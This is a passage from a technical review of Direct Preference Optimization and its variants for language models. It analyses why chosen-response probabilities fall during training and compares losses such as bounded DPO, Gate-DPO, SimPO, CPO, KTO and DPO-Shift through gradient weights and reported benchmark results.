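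*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) later tested the method on Pythia-410M with 5,000 pairs from Helpful and Harmless, and the results were less favourable. The chosen responses lost 12.20 in log-probability, compared with 11.90 under ordinary DPO, while unrelated responses lost 20.27 instead of 27.55. In this model, training on the rejected responses reduced the loss for unrelated responses but did not help the chosen ones.

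### Does the rejected response dominate training?

Another group of papers attributes the falling probabilities to an imbalance between the two halves of the loss. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) divide each response's probability by its probability under the reference model and differentiate the loss with respect to these ratios. The slope is steeper for the rejected response whenever its ratio is the smaller of the two. They conclude from this, without running any experiments, that DPO lowers the rejected response's probability faster than it raises the chosen one's.

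*3D-Properties* uses the probabilities themselves. Differentiating the loss gives

∂L/∂π(y⁺ | x) = −βc / π(y⁺ | x) and ∂L/∂π(y⁻ | x) = +βc / π(y⁻ | x)

so the slopes are inversely proportional to the probabilities. The paper derives three properties from this, whose initials give it its name: a drastic drop in the rejected response, degradation into merely suppressing it, and dispersion of probability onto unseen responses.

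The two papers get different ratios for the same loss. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 at the start of training and the rejected one 0.1, the two slopes are equal by Feng and colleagues' measure, because both responses still have their reference probabilities. By the other measure, the rejected slope is four times as large. The imbalance depends on the choice of variables, and gradient descent on a network adjusts neither set directly.

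To see what training does, give every possible response its own logit. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse this case. They assume that the gradients of different logits have the same length and are at right angles. DPO then pushes the two logits by equal and opposite amounts. For the responses above, in units of the logit push, the result is:

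| | Chosen | Rejected | All others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Slope of the loss in the probability, in units of βc | −2.5 | +10 | 0 |
| Change in logit | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.7 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Change in probability | +0.28 | −0.13 | −0.15 |

The slope of the loss is four times as steep for the rejected response's probability, but the chosen response gains more than twice as much probability as the rejected one loses. The slope measures how much the loss would change if a probability changed slightly, so a steep slope doesn't mean that training changes that probability by a large amount.

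The rejected response's log-probability still falls by more (1.3) than the chosen response's rises (0.7). The difference between these changes depends on the gap between the two probabilities. For whole responses of ordinary length, both probabilities are close to zero, so in this simple model the gain and the loss would be almost equal.

A larger asymmetry remains for single tokens because, as Huang and colleagues also derive, the push on a token's own logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If a chosen token has a probability of 0.9 and a rejected token in a different context has 0.05, the push on the rejected token's logit is 9.5 times as large. But that push can grow little further. When the rejected token's probability falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, 1 − p rises only from 0.95 to 0.9995, while 1/p grows a hundredfold.

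As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, a factor of p cancels the 1/p, as explained earlier, and the shrinking weight c weakens the push further. *InfoPO* (2025) leaves out this factor of p when it concludes that the parameter update becomes very large.

*3D-Properties* concedes that the token gradients have the same scale in the logits, but claims that the problem returns when tokens form a sequence. It gives no derivation, and a sequence's log-probability is only the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The paper also contrasts DPO with reward models, whose two slopes are equal and opposite. But it measures the reward models' slopes with respect to rewards, and DPO's slopes with respect to its own implicit rewards are equal and opposite too. Ma and colleagues make the same comparison across different variables.

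The rejected half of the update can therefore be several times stronger than the chosen half, particularly after SFT has made the chosen tokens likely, but its strength is bounded. A faster fall in the rejected response's log-probability doesn't show that the update is imbalanced, because it must fall faster than the chosen response's whenever both fall and the margin grows.

### Limiting the reward for pushing down

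Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, also describe the rejected response as dominant, but part of their case doesn't depend on slopes. The DPO loss goes to zero if the rejected response's probability does, whatever the probability of the chosen response. Their method, bounded DPO, removes this possibility. In the loss, it replaces π(y⁻ | x) with the mixture

λ π(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ) π₀(y⁻ | x)

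where λ lies between 0 and 1. The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) π₀(y⁻ | x), so beyond some point the loss can improve only if the chosen response becomes more likely.

This gives a lower bound on the chosen response's probability. At the start, the mixture equals π₀(y⁻ | x). If the loss on the pair never rises, the ratio of the chosen probability to the mixture never falls below its starting value. The mixture retains at least the fraction 1 − λ of its starting value, so the chosen response must retain at least that fraction of its starting probability. With λ = 0.5, its log-probability can't drop by more than 0.69. This guarantee may not hold for every pair in a full dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

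With λ = 0.5, bounded DPO's gradient initially pushes the rejected response down half as strongly as it pushes the chosen one up. Once the rejected response has lost 5 in log-probability, the downward push is less than 1% as strong as the upward one. That is a small drop for a response that starts at −100, so bounded DPO soon becomes close to SFT on the chosen response, with a weight that shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely.

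Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.2 with bounded DPO, 25.3 with DPO and 26.5 with DPO-Positive. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with bounded DPO, 72.7 with DPO and 72.5 with DPO-Positive. On grade-school mathematics, the smaller model, trained on a different dataset, solved 30.0% of problems with bounded DPO and 27.5% with DPO. The researchers ran each configuration once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 25% has a sampling error of almost two points, as large as the differences between the methods.

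### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland find that probability moves to the most likely tokens, while *3D-Properties* and Cho and colleagues find that it moves to responses outside the training data. These findings overlap because the model's most likely response is usually not in the training data, but they differ on whether the probability becomes concentrated or spreads out.

Cho and colleagues show that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses falls during DPO, and correctly infer that responses outside the data must have gained probability. But we learn very little from this when responses are of ordinary length. If the two responses start with log-probabilities near −100, all other responses together have practically all the probability both before and after training. The falling total also doesn't show which of them gained.

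The evidence for dispersion in *3D-Properties* comes from a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appear in the preference data. The other eight each started with a probability of 0.12. At first, the probability of the chosen responses rose and that of the rejected ones fell. Later, the chosen responses also lost probability, and the two unseen responses gained it.

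The unseen responses probably gained probability because the four prompts share the network's hidden layers. Unequal slopes can't explain the gain. In Ma and colleagues' model with separate logits, the earlier rule for tokens outside a pair applies to whole responses, so a response outside the pair gains probability only if the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one. Late in the experiment the rejected responses were very unlikely, so by this rule the unseen responses should have lost probability. The paper suggests that shared words cause the same effect in language models, but the small network's responses contain no words.

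Which answer is right depends on the context and on the rejected token:

| Situation | What happens to the probability |
|---|---|
| Both responses have the same context | All tokens outside the pair gain or lose by the same factor. They gain if the rejected token was more likely than the chosen one. |
| Only the rejected response has this context, and its token is unlikely | Probability moves towards the model's favourite token. |
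| Only the rejected response has this context, and its token is the favourite | All other tokens gain. |
| The change carries over from another context | Other tokens can gain, depending on what the contexts share. |

Rejected responses from another source are more likely than the model's own samples to contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so they should cause more squeezing. Even in these responses, only some tokens have low probability.

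Measurements from language models mostly suggest that the displaced probability concentrates on the most likely output. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M run, that output's log-probability rose by 5.85, while log-probabilities fell by 11.90 for chosen responses, 26.35 for rejected ones and 27.55 for unrelated ones. If the probability had spread across unseen responses, the unrelated ones would have risen. But the effect varies greatly between models. With LLaMA-7B on the same dataset, the chosen responses lost only 0.06 and the rejected ones 0.88. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses gained 1.13.

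### Smoothing the step in the output layer

Two methods from 2026 try to reduce squeezing during training. One is based on the curvature of the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the simplified setting Ren and Sutherland use, a negative gradient changes the predictions fastest in the directions where the loss curves most.

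Logits-SAM first makes a trial move, shifting the output layer a distance ρ in the direction that raises the DPO loss. It computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights. In the four-token example with D rejected, the trial move makes D slightly more likely and A slightly less likely. The gradient at that point raises A's logit by a little less than 0.6, so A gains less than it would without the trial move. The extra computation lengthens training by 2–3%.

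In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, logits-SAM raised the chosen responses' log-probability and stopped the most likely response from gaining. Luo and colleagues also compared the quality of the answers, using Pythia-2.8B for the first four tests and Mistral-7B for the last two. All figures are win rates in percent as judged by a language model:

| Test | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless, against the SFT model | 70.5 | 72.3 |
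| Helpful and Harmless, against the chosen responses | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| TL;DR, against the SFT model | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, against the chosen responses | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 23.1 |

The gains depend on ρ. In the first test, 10⁻⁴ worked best, and values ten times smaller or larger did worse than plain DPO. The trial move is also very small, because a logit can shift by at most ρ times the length of the hidden embedding. With an embedding of length 100 and ρ = 10⁻⁴, the shift is at most 0.01. It is surprising that such a small correction would raise win rates by several points, so reduced squeezing may not be the whole reason.

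Likelihood displacement can occur without squeezing. In the earlier three-token example where only the hidden embedding could change, the chosen token's probability fell because of the directions of the unembeddings. Luo and colleagues, however, treat squeezing and likelihood displacement as two names for the same effect.

They also repeated Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. These are the shares of harmful prompts that the model refused, in percent:

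| Model | Training prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 80.5 | 72.3 |
| DPO | 77.0 | 70.8 |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| DPO on the half of the pairs that CHES selects | 84.6 | 78.5 |
| The same, with logits-SAM | 93.2 | 87.7 |

Luo and colleagues used a fifth of the original learning rate, and plain DPO lowered refusals on the training prompts by only 3.5 points, compared with almost 26 in the original experiment. This supports the suspicion that the high learning rate caused much of the original collapse. Filtering by embedding similarity helped more than logits-SAM, and combining the two worked best.

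### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Gate-DPO, the method that Mouiche and Bahi propose, weakens the negative gradient once a rejected response has become unlikely. It multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a gate g:

L = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − g · r̂(x, y⁻) ), with g = σ( α(s − τ) )

Here s is the geometric mean of the rejected tokens' probabilities, τ is a threshold and α sets how sharply the gate closes. g is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. With the default values τ = 0.10 and α = 50, the gate is 0.99 for a response with s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05. A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and uses a threshold of 0.005, and its gate never drops below 0.44.

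The gate also strengthens the push on the chosen response, because it shrinks the margin in the loss and so keeps c larger for longer. The two responses now have different weights, so the opposing pushes on their shared opening words no longer cancel exactly, which leaves a small SFT push on those words.

For Pythia-410M on Helpful and Harmless, the log-probabilities changed as follows. Cal-DPO, an existing variant that also pulls each implicit reward towards a fixed target, is included for comparison:

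| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | +14.45 | −27.55 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | +7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −7.31 | +8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +1.30 | −7.60 | +8.90 | −3.86 |

The chosen responses also became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets tested. Weakening the negative gradient reversed the fall, which is good evidence that a strong negative gradient causes much of it. The evidence is weaker that the gate has to detect unlikely responses, because Cal-DPO does almost as well without a gate. The two gates also had similar effects despite differing greatly in strength, so applying a constant factor of about one half to every rejected response would be a useful control.

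Evidence that the answers improved is limited. With GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges, the gated models won more often than their ungated counterparts in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. But these comparisons used only 30 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about nine points if every prompt counts once. The 32 comparisons also share prompts and models, so they aren't independent. Mouiche and Bahi leave human judgments and standard benchmarks to future work.

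## How the variants change the gradient

A DPO step combines the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, g⁺, with the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability, g⁻, and weights both by βc. Its variants use the same two gradients but weight them differently.

### Two directions and two weights

If a loss depends on the model only through the two log-probabilities, the chain rule gives its gradient step the form

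Δθ = η ( w⁺g⁺ − w⁻g⁻ )

Here w⁺ is how fast the loss falls as the chosen log-probability rises, and w⁻ is how fast it falls as the rejected log-probability drops. For a small step, Yuan and colleagues derive the changes

Δ log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ η ( w⁺‖g⁺‖² − w⁻⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ )

Δ log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ η ( w⁺⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − w⁻‖g⁻‖² )

With positive weights, the chosen response gains log-probability as long as ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is at most (w⁺/w⁻)‖g⁺‖², and the rejected response loses it as long as ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is at most (w⁻/w⁺)‖g⁻‖². Equal weights give the conditions for DPO. A higher w⁺/w⁻ makes the condition for the chosen response easier to meet but the condition for the rejected response harder to meet.

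Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, call the weights incentives and the gradients scores, and the whole formula the incentive-score decomposition. They solve both conditions for the ratio. If the gradients have a positive cosine similarity ρ, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls when

ρ · ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖ ≤ w⁺/w⁻ ≤ (1/ρ) · ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖

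The paper calls this range the disentanglement band. Both responses become less likely when the ratio is below the band and more likely when it is above. If the cosine is 0.85 and the rejected gradient is 1.3 times as long as the chosen one, the band runs from 1.11 to 1.53. DPO, with a ratio of 1, would lower the probability of both responses, while a method with a ratio of 2 would raise both. At a cosine of 0.4, the band would run from 0.52 to 3.25, and DPO's ratio would fall inside it.

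A small DPO step never narrows the gap between a pair's two log-probabilities, because it weights the two responses equally. With unequal weights, the gap can shrink. In the example with a cosine of 0.85, this happens if the chosen response's weight is more than about 5.6 times the rejected one's, because the push to raise the chosen response's log-probability raises the rejected one's even more.

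The band describes only the two responses in the pair, so it doesn't show which other tokens gain probability in the squeezing effect, although Chen, Wu and colleagues say their analysis also explains that effect. Like Yuan and colleagues' condition, the band applies only to a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair.

### The losses side by side

The table gives each method's loss on one pair and the weights that follow from it. It includes self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which pulls each response towards its own target. In the table:

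- ℓ is a response's log-probability, and d is its change from the reference model.
- n is the number of tokens, and a = ℓ/n is the average log-probability per token.
- c is 1 − σ(u), where u is the expression inside that loss's sigmoid.
- γ, λ and t are positive constants.

| Method | Loss | w⁺ | w⁻ | Ratio w⁺/w⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ( β(d⁺ − d⁻) ) | βc | βc | 1 |
| IPO | ( d⁺ − d⁻ − 1/(2β) )² | 1/β − 2(d⁺ − d⁻) | same as w⁺ | 1 |
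| SimPO | −log σ( β(a⁺ − a⁻) − γ ) | βc/n⁺ | βc/n⁻ | n⁻/n⁺ |
| CPO | −log σ( β(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻) ) − λℓ⁺ | βc + λ | βc | 1 + λ/(βc) |
| ORPO | −a⁺ − λ log σ( o⁺ − o⁻ ) | (1 + λc/(1 − P⁺)) / n⁺ | λc / ((1 − P⁻) n⁻) | 11 in the example below |
| DPO-Positive | −log σ( β(d⁺ − d⁻ − λ max(0, −d⁺)) ) | βc(1 + λ) if d⁺ < 0, otherwise βc | βc | 1 + λ or 1 |
| KTO | −λ⁺σ( β(d⁺ − K) ) − λ⁻σ( β(K − d⁻) ) | λ⁺β σ′( β(d⁺ − K) ) | λ⁻β σ′( β(d⁻ − K) ) | λ⁺/λ⁻ at the start |
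| SPPO | (d⁺ − t)² + (d⁻ + t)² | 2(t − d⁺) | 2(t + d⁻) | (t − d⁺)/(t + d⁻) |

For ORPO, P = eᵃ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and o = log( P/(1 − P) ) is its log-odds. For KTO, K estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model, and training treats it as a constant. σ′ = σ(1 − σ) is the slope of the sigmoid. Yuan and colleagues give a similar table, but following its signs for IPO, KTO and SPPO literally would reverse the direction of training.

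IPO's weights fall steadily as the gap grows, reach zero at the target 1/(2β), and turn negative beyond it. If a pair's gap exceeds the target, IPO therefore pushes the gap back down, which DPO never does.

IPO also exists in two versions. The published loss uses whole log-probabilities, as in the table, but its inventors later said that averages per token work better. TRL, a widely used training library, averages over tokens, as Yuan and colleagues note. Averaging changes the ratio from 1 to n⁻/n⁺ and also changes the target. With β = 0.1, the target is a total gap of 5 in the published version and a gap of 5 per token in the averaged version, or 1,000 in total for two responses of 200 tokens each. Results for "IPO" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced them.

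### Length normalisation

SimPO divides each response's log-probability by the number of tokens in the response. If the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 200, each chosen token gets a weight of 1/50 and each rejected token 1/200, so a chosen token has four times the weight of a rejected one. If the lengths are swapped, a chosen token has a quarter of the weight of a rejected one.

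Whether this helps depends on how the length of a response's gradient grows with the number of tokens. It grows in proportion to that number if all the token gradients point the same way, but only with its square root if they are at right angles to one another. The next table covers both cases for a cosine of 0.85. It sets the length of the shorter response's gradient and the smaller of each method's two weights to 1, so only the signs and relative sizes within a cell matter.

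| Tokens (chosen, rejected) | Growth of gradient length | DPO: change in chosen, rejected | SimPO: change in chosen, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 200 | proportional | −2.4, −12.6 | +0.6, −2.4 |
| 50, 200 | square root | −0.7, −2.3 | +2.3, +2.8 |
| 200, 50 | proportional | +12.6, +2.4 | +2.4, −0.6 |
| 200, 50 | square root | +2.3, +0.7 | −2.8, −2.3 |

Yuan and colleagues expect SimPO to raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's more often than DPO does when the responses differ greatly in length. The rows with proportional growth are consistent with this. In the other two rows, SimPO overcorrects, and the ordinary gap shrinks by 0.5 although the gap per token grows.

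The last row matters most in practice, because chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones. When they are, length normalisation gives the rejected gradient more weight than the chosen gradient, which can cause likelihood displacement where DPO would not. Real gradients probably fall between the two cases, so we can't tell from the table which method causes more displacement.

### Target margins and the reference model

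SimPO's constant γ sets a target for the margin. DPO has a target too, if one moves the reference model's terms to the other side. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, write it as

β [ log π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x) ]

which differs from pair to pair and can be negative. With a negative target, c can shrink before the model ranks the pair correctly, as described earlier. With a positive one, c can stay large for a pair that the model already ranks correctly. For example, if β is 0.1 and the reference model prefers the chosen response by 20, the target is +2, and c is still 0.5 when the model merely keeps that gap. Deng and colleagues call the first problem underfitting and the second overfitting.

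SimPO uses the same target margin, γ, for all pairs. With γ = 0.5, two responses with equal average log-probabilities give c = 0.62, and a wrongly ranked pair gives a larger c. Deng and colleagues see a risk of overfitting, because correctly ranked pairs with a margin below γ also get a strong push. Their method, AMaPO, sets a separate target for each pair, which is large for wrongly ranked pairs and zero for correctly ranked ones.

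A target changes c, which multiplies both weights in DPO and SimPO, so the ratio of the weights stays the same. A target therefore can't prevent displacement in a step on a single pair, but it does affect which pairs have the most effect in a batch.

Removing the reference model also leaves the ratio unchanged and saves the memory that a second model would need, but it makes the starting value of c depend on the responses themselves. For example, two responses of 50 and 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token have total log-probabilities of −50 and −200. In CPO with β = 0.1, c is then about 0.0000003 if the short response is chosen and almost exactly 1 if the long one is. CPO's comparison term therefore contributes almost no gradient when the short response is chosen. In DPO both pairs start at c = 0.5, because the reference model cancels the difference in length. SimPO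 avoids the problem by averaging log-probabilities over tokens.

### Adding a supervised term for the chosen response

CPO adds λ to the weight of the chosen gradient and leaves the rejected weight unchanged. As Yuan and colleagues point out, this makes it easier for the chosen response to rise, but the usual settings make the change much larger than a small correction. With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight is 21. When c falls to 0.05, the ratio is 201, so training on a learned pair is close to pure SFT. To keep the ratio in the band from 1.11 to 1.53, λ would have to start between about 0.005 and 0.026 and then shrink along with c.

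Chen, Wu and colleagues found that the ratio in their CPO runs was often at or above the upper edge of the band. Both responses tended to become more likely, as expected with such a high ratio.

If a training library averages the supervised term over tokens instead of summing it, λ = 1 has the effect of λ = 0.005 for a 200-token response, and the ratio at c = 0.5 drops from 21 to 1.1.

ORPO averages both of its loss terms over tokens. For two responses of equal length with P = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, w⁺ is proportional to 1.1 and w⁻ to 0.1, a ratio of 11. ORPO is therefore mostly SFT on the chosen response, with a weak gradient against the rejected one.

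DPO-Positive adds weight to the chosen response's gradient only when that response is less likely than it was under the reference model. Otherwise, the method is identical to DPO. When the extra weight applies, the ratio of the chosen gradient's weight to the rejected gradient's weight is 1 + λ. In Yuan and colleagues' version, β does not multiply the penalty, so the ratio is 1 + λ/β. They set λ to 50, which makes the chosen gradient count at least 51 times as much as the rejected one in either version.

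Two older methods, RRHF and SLiC-HF, push the preferred and rejected responses apart with constant force until the gap between them reaches a threshold. After that, they stop pushing the rejected response down, and only the supervised term remains.

### Treating the two responses separately

In KTO and SPPO, the loss is the sum of one term for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. KTO was designed for unpaired data, in which each response is labelled only as good or bad.

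KTO's weights follow the slope of the sigmoid, which is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends. With β = 0.1 and K = 0, a chosen response whose log-probability has fallen by 50 keeps less than 3% of its starting weight. KTO therefore does little to raise the probability of a chosen response that has fallen a long way. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) lists KTO with log σ in place of σ. In that version, the weight of such a response would approach its maximum instead. Yuan and colleagues make no general prediction for KTO, because its ratio depends on λ⁺ and λ⁻, which developers tune for each task.

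SPPO's weights change with displacement. Their ratio starts at 1 and exceeds 1 when d⁺ + d⁻ is negative. With t = 50, if both responses have lost 10 in log-probability, the ratio is 60/40 = 1.5. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the ratio always exceeds 1, but they leave out the reference model and use the log-probabilities themselves, which are negative, instead of the changes.

DIL-BCE, a loss derived from imitation learning, responds much more strongly, with w⁺ = σ(−d⁺) and w⁻ = σ(d⁻). If d⁺ and d⁻ are both −5, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so DIL-BCE keeps raising the probability of the chosen response and almost stops lowering that of the rejected one. DPO would still weight the two responses equally. In Chen, Wu and colleagues' experiments, DIL-BCE stayed inside the band and closer to its centre than CPO did.

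Separate terms do not guarantee this. DDRO, another loss with one term per response, left the band on Pythia-2.8B in the same study. Separate terms give each response's gradient its own weight, but the gradients still overlap because both responses depend on the same parameters.

### Which curves rose and fell on TL;DR

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR with ten of these losses. They started from the instruction-tuned versions without further SFT, trained small added matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights, and made one pass over the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. They describe the curves for Mistral 7B, measured on the evaluation set, as follows:

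| Method | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, and R-DPO, which adds a correction for length | falls | falls further |
| SimPO and IPO, averaged per token | falls | falls |
| SPPO | rises | falls |
| CPO, DPO-Positive, RRHF, SLiC-HF | rises | no overall direction stated |

As mentioned earlier, the paper contradicts itself about DPO on Mistral, and DPO lowered both curves on Llama-3 8B. The paper's only general statement about the other methods on Llama-3 8B is that the two curves tended to rise and fall together from step to step. It doesn't describe the KTO curves for either model.

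The results for the methods with a supervised term fit their high ratios well. SPPO's results fit only partly, because a ratio above 1 makes it easier for the chosen response's probability to rise and harder for the rejected one's to fall, yet the rejected one's still fell. The falls under SimPO and IPO are not directly comparable with the others because they are averages per token. Such an average gives long responses no more influence than short ones, so it can fall while the average log-probability of whole responses rises.

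These runs also compare complete methods, each with its own settings, rather than varying only the ratio. They are therefore weaker evidence for the ratio's effect than the agreement suggests.

### The two jobs of β

In the derivation of DPO, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β should let the model move further. However, β also multiplies the gradient. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), where Δ = d⁺ − d⁻ is the growth of the gap between the two log-probabilities. At the start of training, Δ = 0 and the slope has size β/2.

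Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. Across a twentyfold range of β, the size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%. As β shrank, the final KL divergence from the reference model rose to 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and peaked at 0.83 at β = 0.002. It fell at still smaller values, and at the smallest the model hardly moved.

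A simple model of stopping explains the peak. Suppose that training on a pair effectively ends when the size of the slope drops below some tolerance τ. Solving βσ(−βΔ) = τ gives

Δ = (1/β) log( β/τ − 1 )

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is too weak from the start to open a gap. The gap is widest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks for larger values.

IPO's slope at the start of training has size 1/β so, unlike DPO's, it grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, IPO's slope is 10 and DPO's is 0.05, a ratio of 200. At β = 0.01, the ratio is 20,000. With plain gradient descent, comparing the two methods at the same β and learning rate would mostly measure the difference in step size.

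AdamW hides much of this, because its rescaling of gradients largely cancels a constant factor. Kruzhilov estimates that it does so throughout the usual range of β from 0.01 to 0.2. But comparisons at equal β can still mislead, for two reasons that no optimiser removes:

- The methods have different goals. At β = 0.1, published IPO stops pushing once the gap has grown by 5, while DPO at that point still pushes with three quarters of its initial strength.
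- β changes the ratio in CPO. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 with λ = 1 and c = 0.5 raises the ratio from 21 to 201.

DPO loss values also can't be compared across β, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov compared two runs, the second with half the learning rate and twice the β of the first. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one model ended about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence.

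Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant, which leaves the optimum unchanged and makes the initial slope 1/2 for every β. As β approaches zero, the slope stays at 1/2 however wide the gap becomes. This kind of constant weight made Rafailov and colleagues' baseline break down, and Kruzhilov's runs at β = 0 were also less stable than the others.

### Choosing the ratio directly

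If the ratio decides whether the chosen response falls, one can simply set it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − f · r̂(x, y⁻) )

The ratio becomes 1/f. In the example with a band from 1.11 to 1.53, f would have to be between 0.65 and 0.90. Gate-DPO has the same form, but its gate depends on how likely the rejected response is, whereas f is fixed or follows a schedule.

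Yang and colleagues compare one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same starting point. To first order, DPO-Shift makes two quantities differ from their values under DPO. The chosen response's log-probability is higher by an amount proportional to (1 − f)⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩, and a smoothed measure of how often the model ranks pairs correctly differs by an amount proportional to (1 − f)(⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²). These formulas hold at the start of training, when c is 1/2 for both methods. Later, f also affects c.

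The researchers describe this as a trade-off, in which the chosen response gains probability and the margin suffers. They checked the signs on UltraFeedback with Llama-3 8B after SFT. ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² was negative for 81.7%. One can work out from these two figures how many pairs show the trade-off:

| Share of pairs | Effect on chosen response, compared with DPO | Effect on margin, compared with DPO |
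|---|---|---|
| 53.1% | higher | smaller |
| 28.6% | lower | smaller |
| 18.3% | higher | larger |

The trade-off thus holds on average, but for only about half of the pairs. For more than a quarter of all pairs, reducing the rejected response's probability less strongly is worse in both respects, because the two gradients point in partly opposite directions and lowering the rejected response's probability raises the chosen one's. Yang and colleagues recommend an f close to 1. In their experiments with Llama-3 8B and Qwen2-7B, DPO-Shift largely removed displacement and showed the predicted trade-off.

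As with Gate-DPO, DPO-Shift's unequal weights leave a small SFT push on text that the two responses share. In one UltraFeedback pair that Yang and colleagues print, the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female." DPO's gradient is zero on this pair, but DPO-Shift makes "Female" more likely, even though the pair contains no preference.

A fixed f can't suit all pairs or all stages of training. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest dividing each gradient by its length, which makes w⁺/w⁻ equal to ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖. Both conditions then hold for any cosine, because this ratio is the centre of the disentanglement band on a logarithmic scale. Chen, Wu and colleagues implement a version of this, called reward calibration, which rescales the two gradients without changing the value of the loss. If DPO's rejected gradient is 1.3 times as long as the chosen one, reward calibration multiplies w⁺ by 1.14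 and w⁻ by 0.88.

To reduce computation, the method measures gradient lengths only in the output layer or the last adapter layers, and it smooths the ratios with a moving average over steps. Training Mistral-7B took 11.4 hours instead of 11. In models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B, calibrated runs more often reached a state where the probability of the rejected responses fell and that of the chosen ones did not.

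The moving average limits what the method can do for individual pairs. At a cosine of 0.85, the band extends only 15% below its centre and 18% above it. A pair whose gradient lengths differ from the average by more than that is still outside the band. Keeping the chosen response's probability from falling is also not the best goal in every situation, according to the paper.

### Changing the divergence

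Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, start from the RLHF objective instead of the gradient. They replace the KL penalty with a more general one. Let t be the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The penalty is the sum, over all responses, of π₀(y | x) f(t), where f is a function with f(1) = 0. The KL divergence has f(t) = t log t. Repeating the derivation of DPO gives the loss

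L = −log σ( β f′(t⁺) − β f′(t⁻) )

The derivation works if f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero, a condition that also allows some functions that are not convex.

Pipano and colleagues then prove that exactly the same loss follows from a weaker penalty, one that covers only the responses in the dataset. Under the weaker penalty, probability can move to unseen responses at no cost. Suppose that the best unseen response has the reward R, at least as high as any in the dataset. For an ordinary convex f, the optimal policy then gives a response with reward r the ratio t that solves

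f′(t) = (r − R) / β

For the KL divergence, this gives log t = −1 − (R − r)/β. The log-probability of every response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, falls by at least 1. If β = 0.1 and a chosen response has a reward 1 below R, its log-probability falls by 11.

The loss of at least 1 arises because t log t has its minimum at t = 1/e. Pipano and colleagues call f displacement-resistant if its minimum is at t = 1 or higher. They prove that this condition is necessary, since a lower minimum forces all responses in the dataset below their reference probabilities whenever a better unseen response exists. They do not prove that it is sufficient, and a minimum at exactly t = 1 still allows every response in the dataset to become less likely. The theory also covers only some of the loss function's many optimal solutions, and it does not describe the path that training takes.

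SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1. In the example with a reward difference of 1, the chosen response would lose about 1.75 instead of 11.

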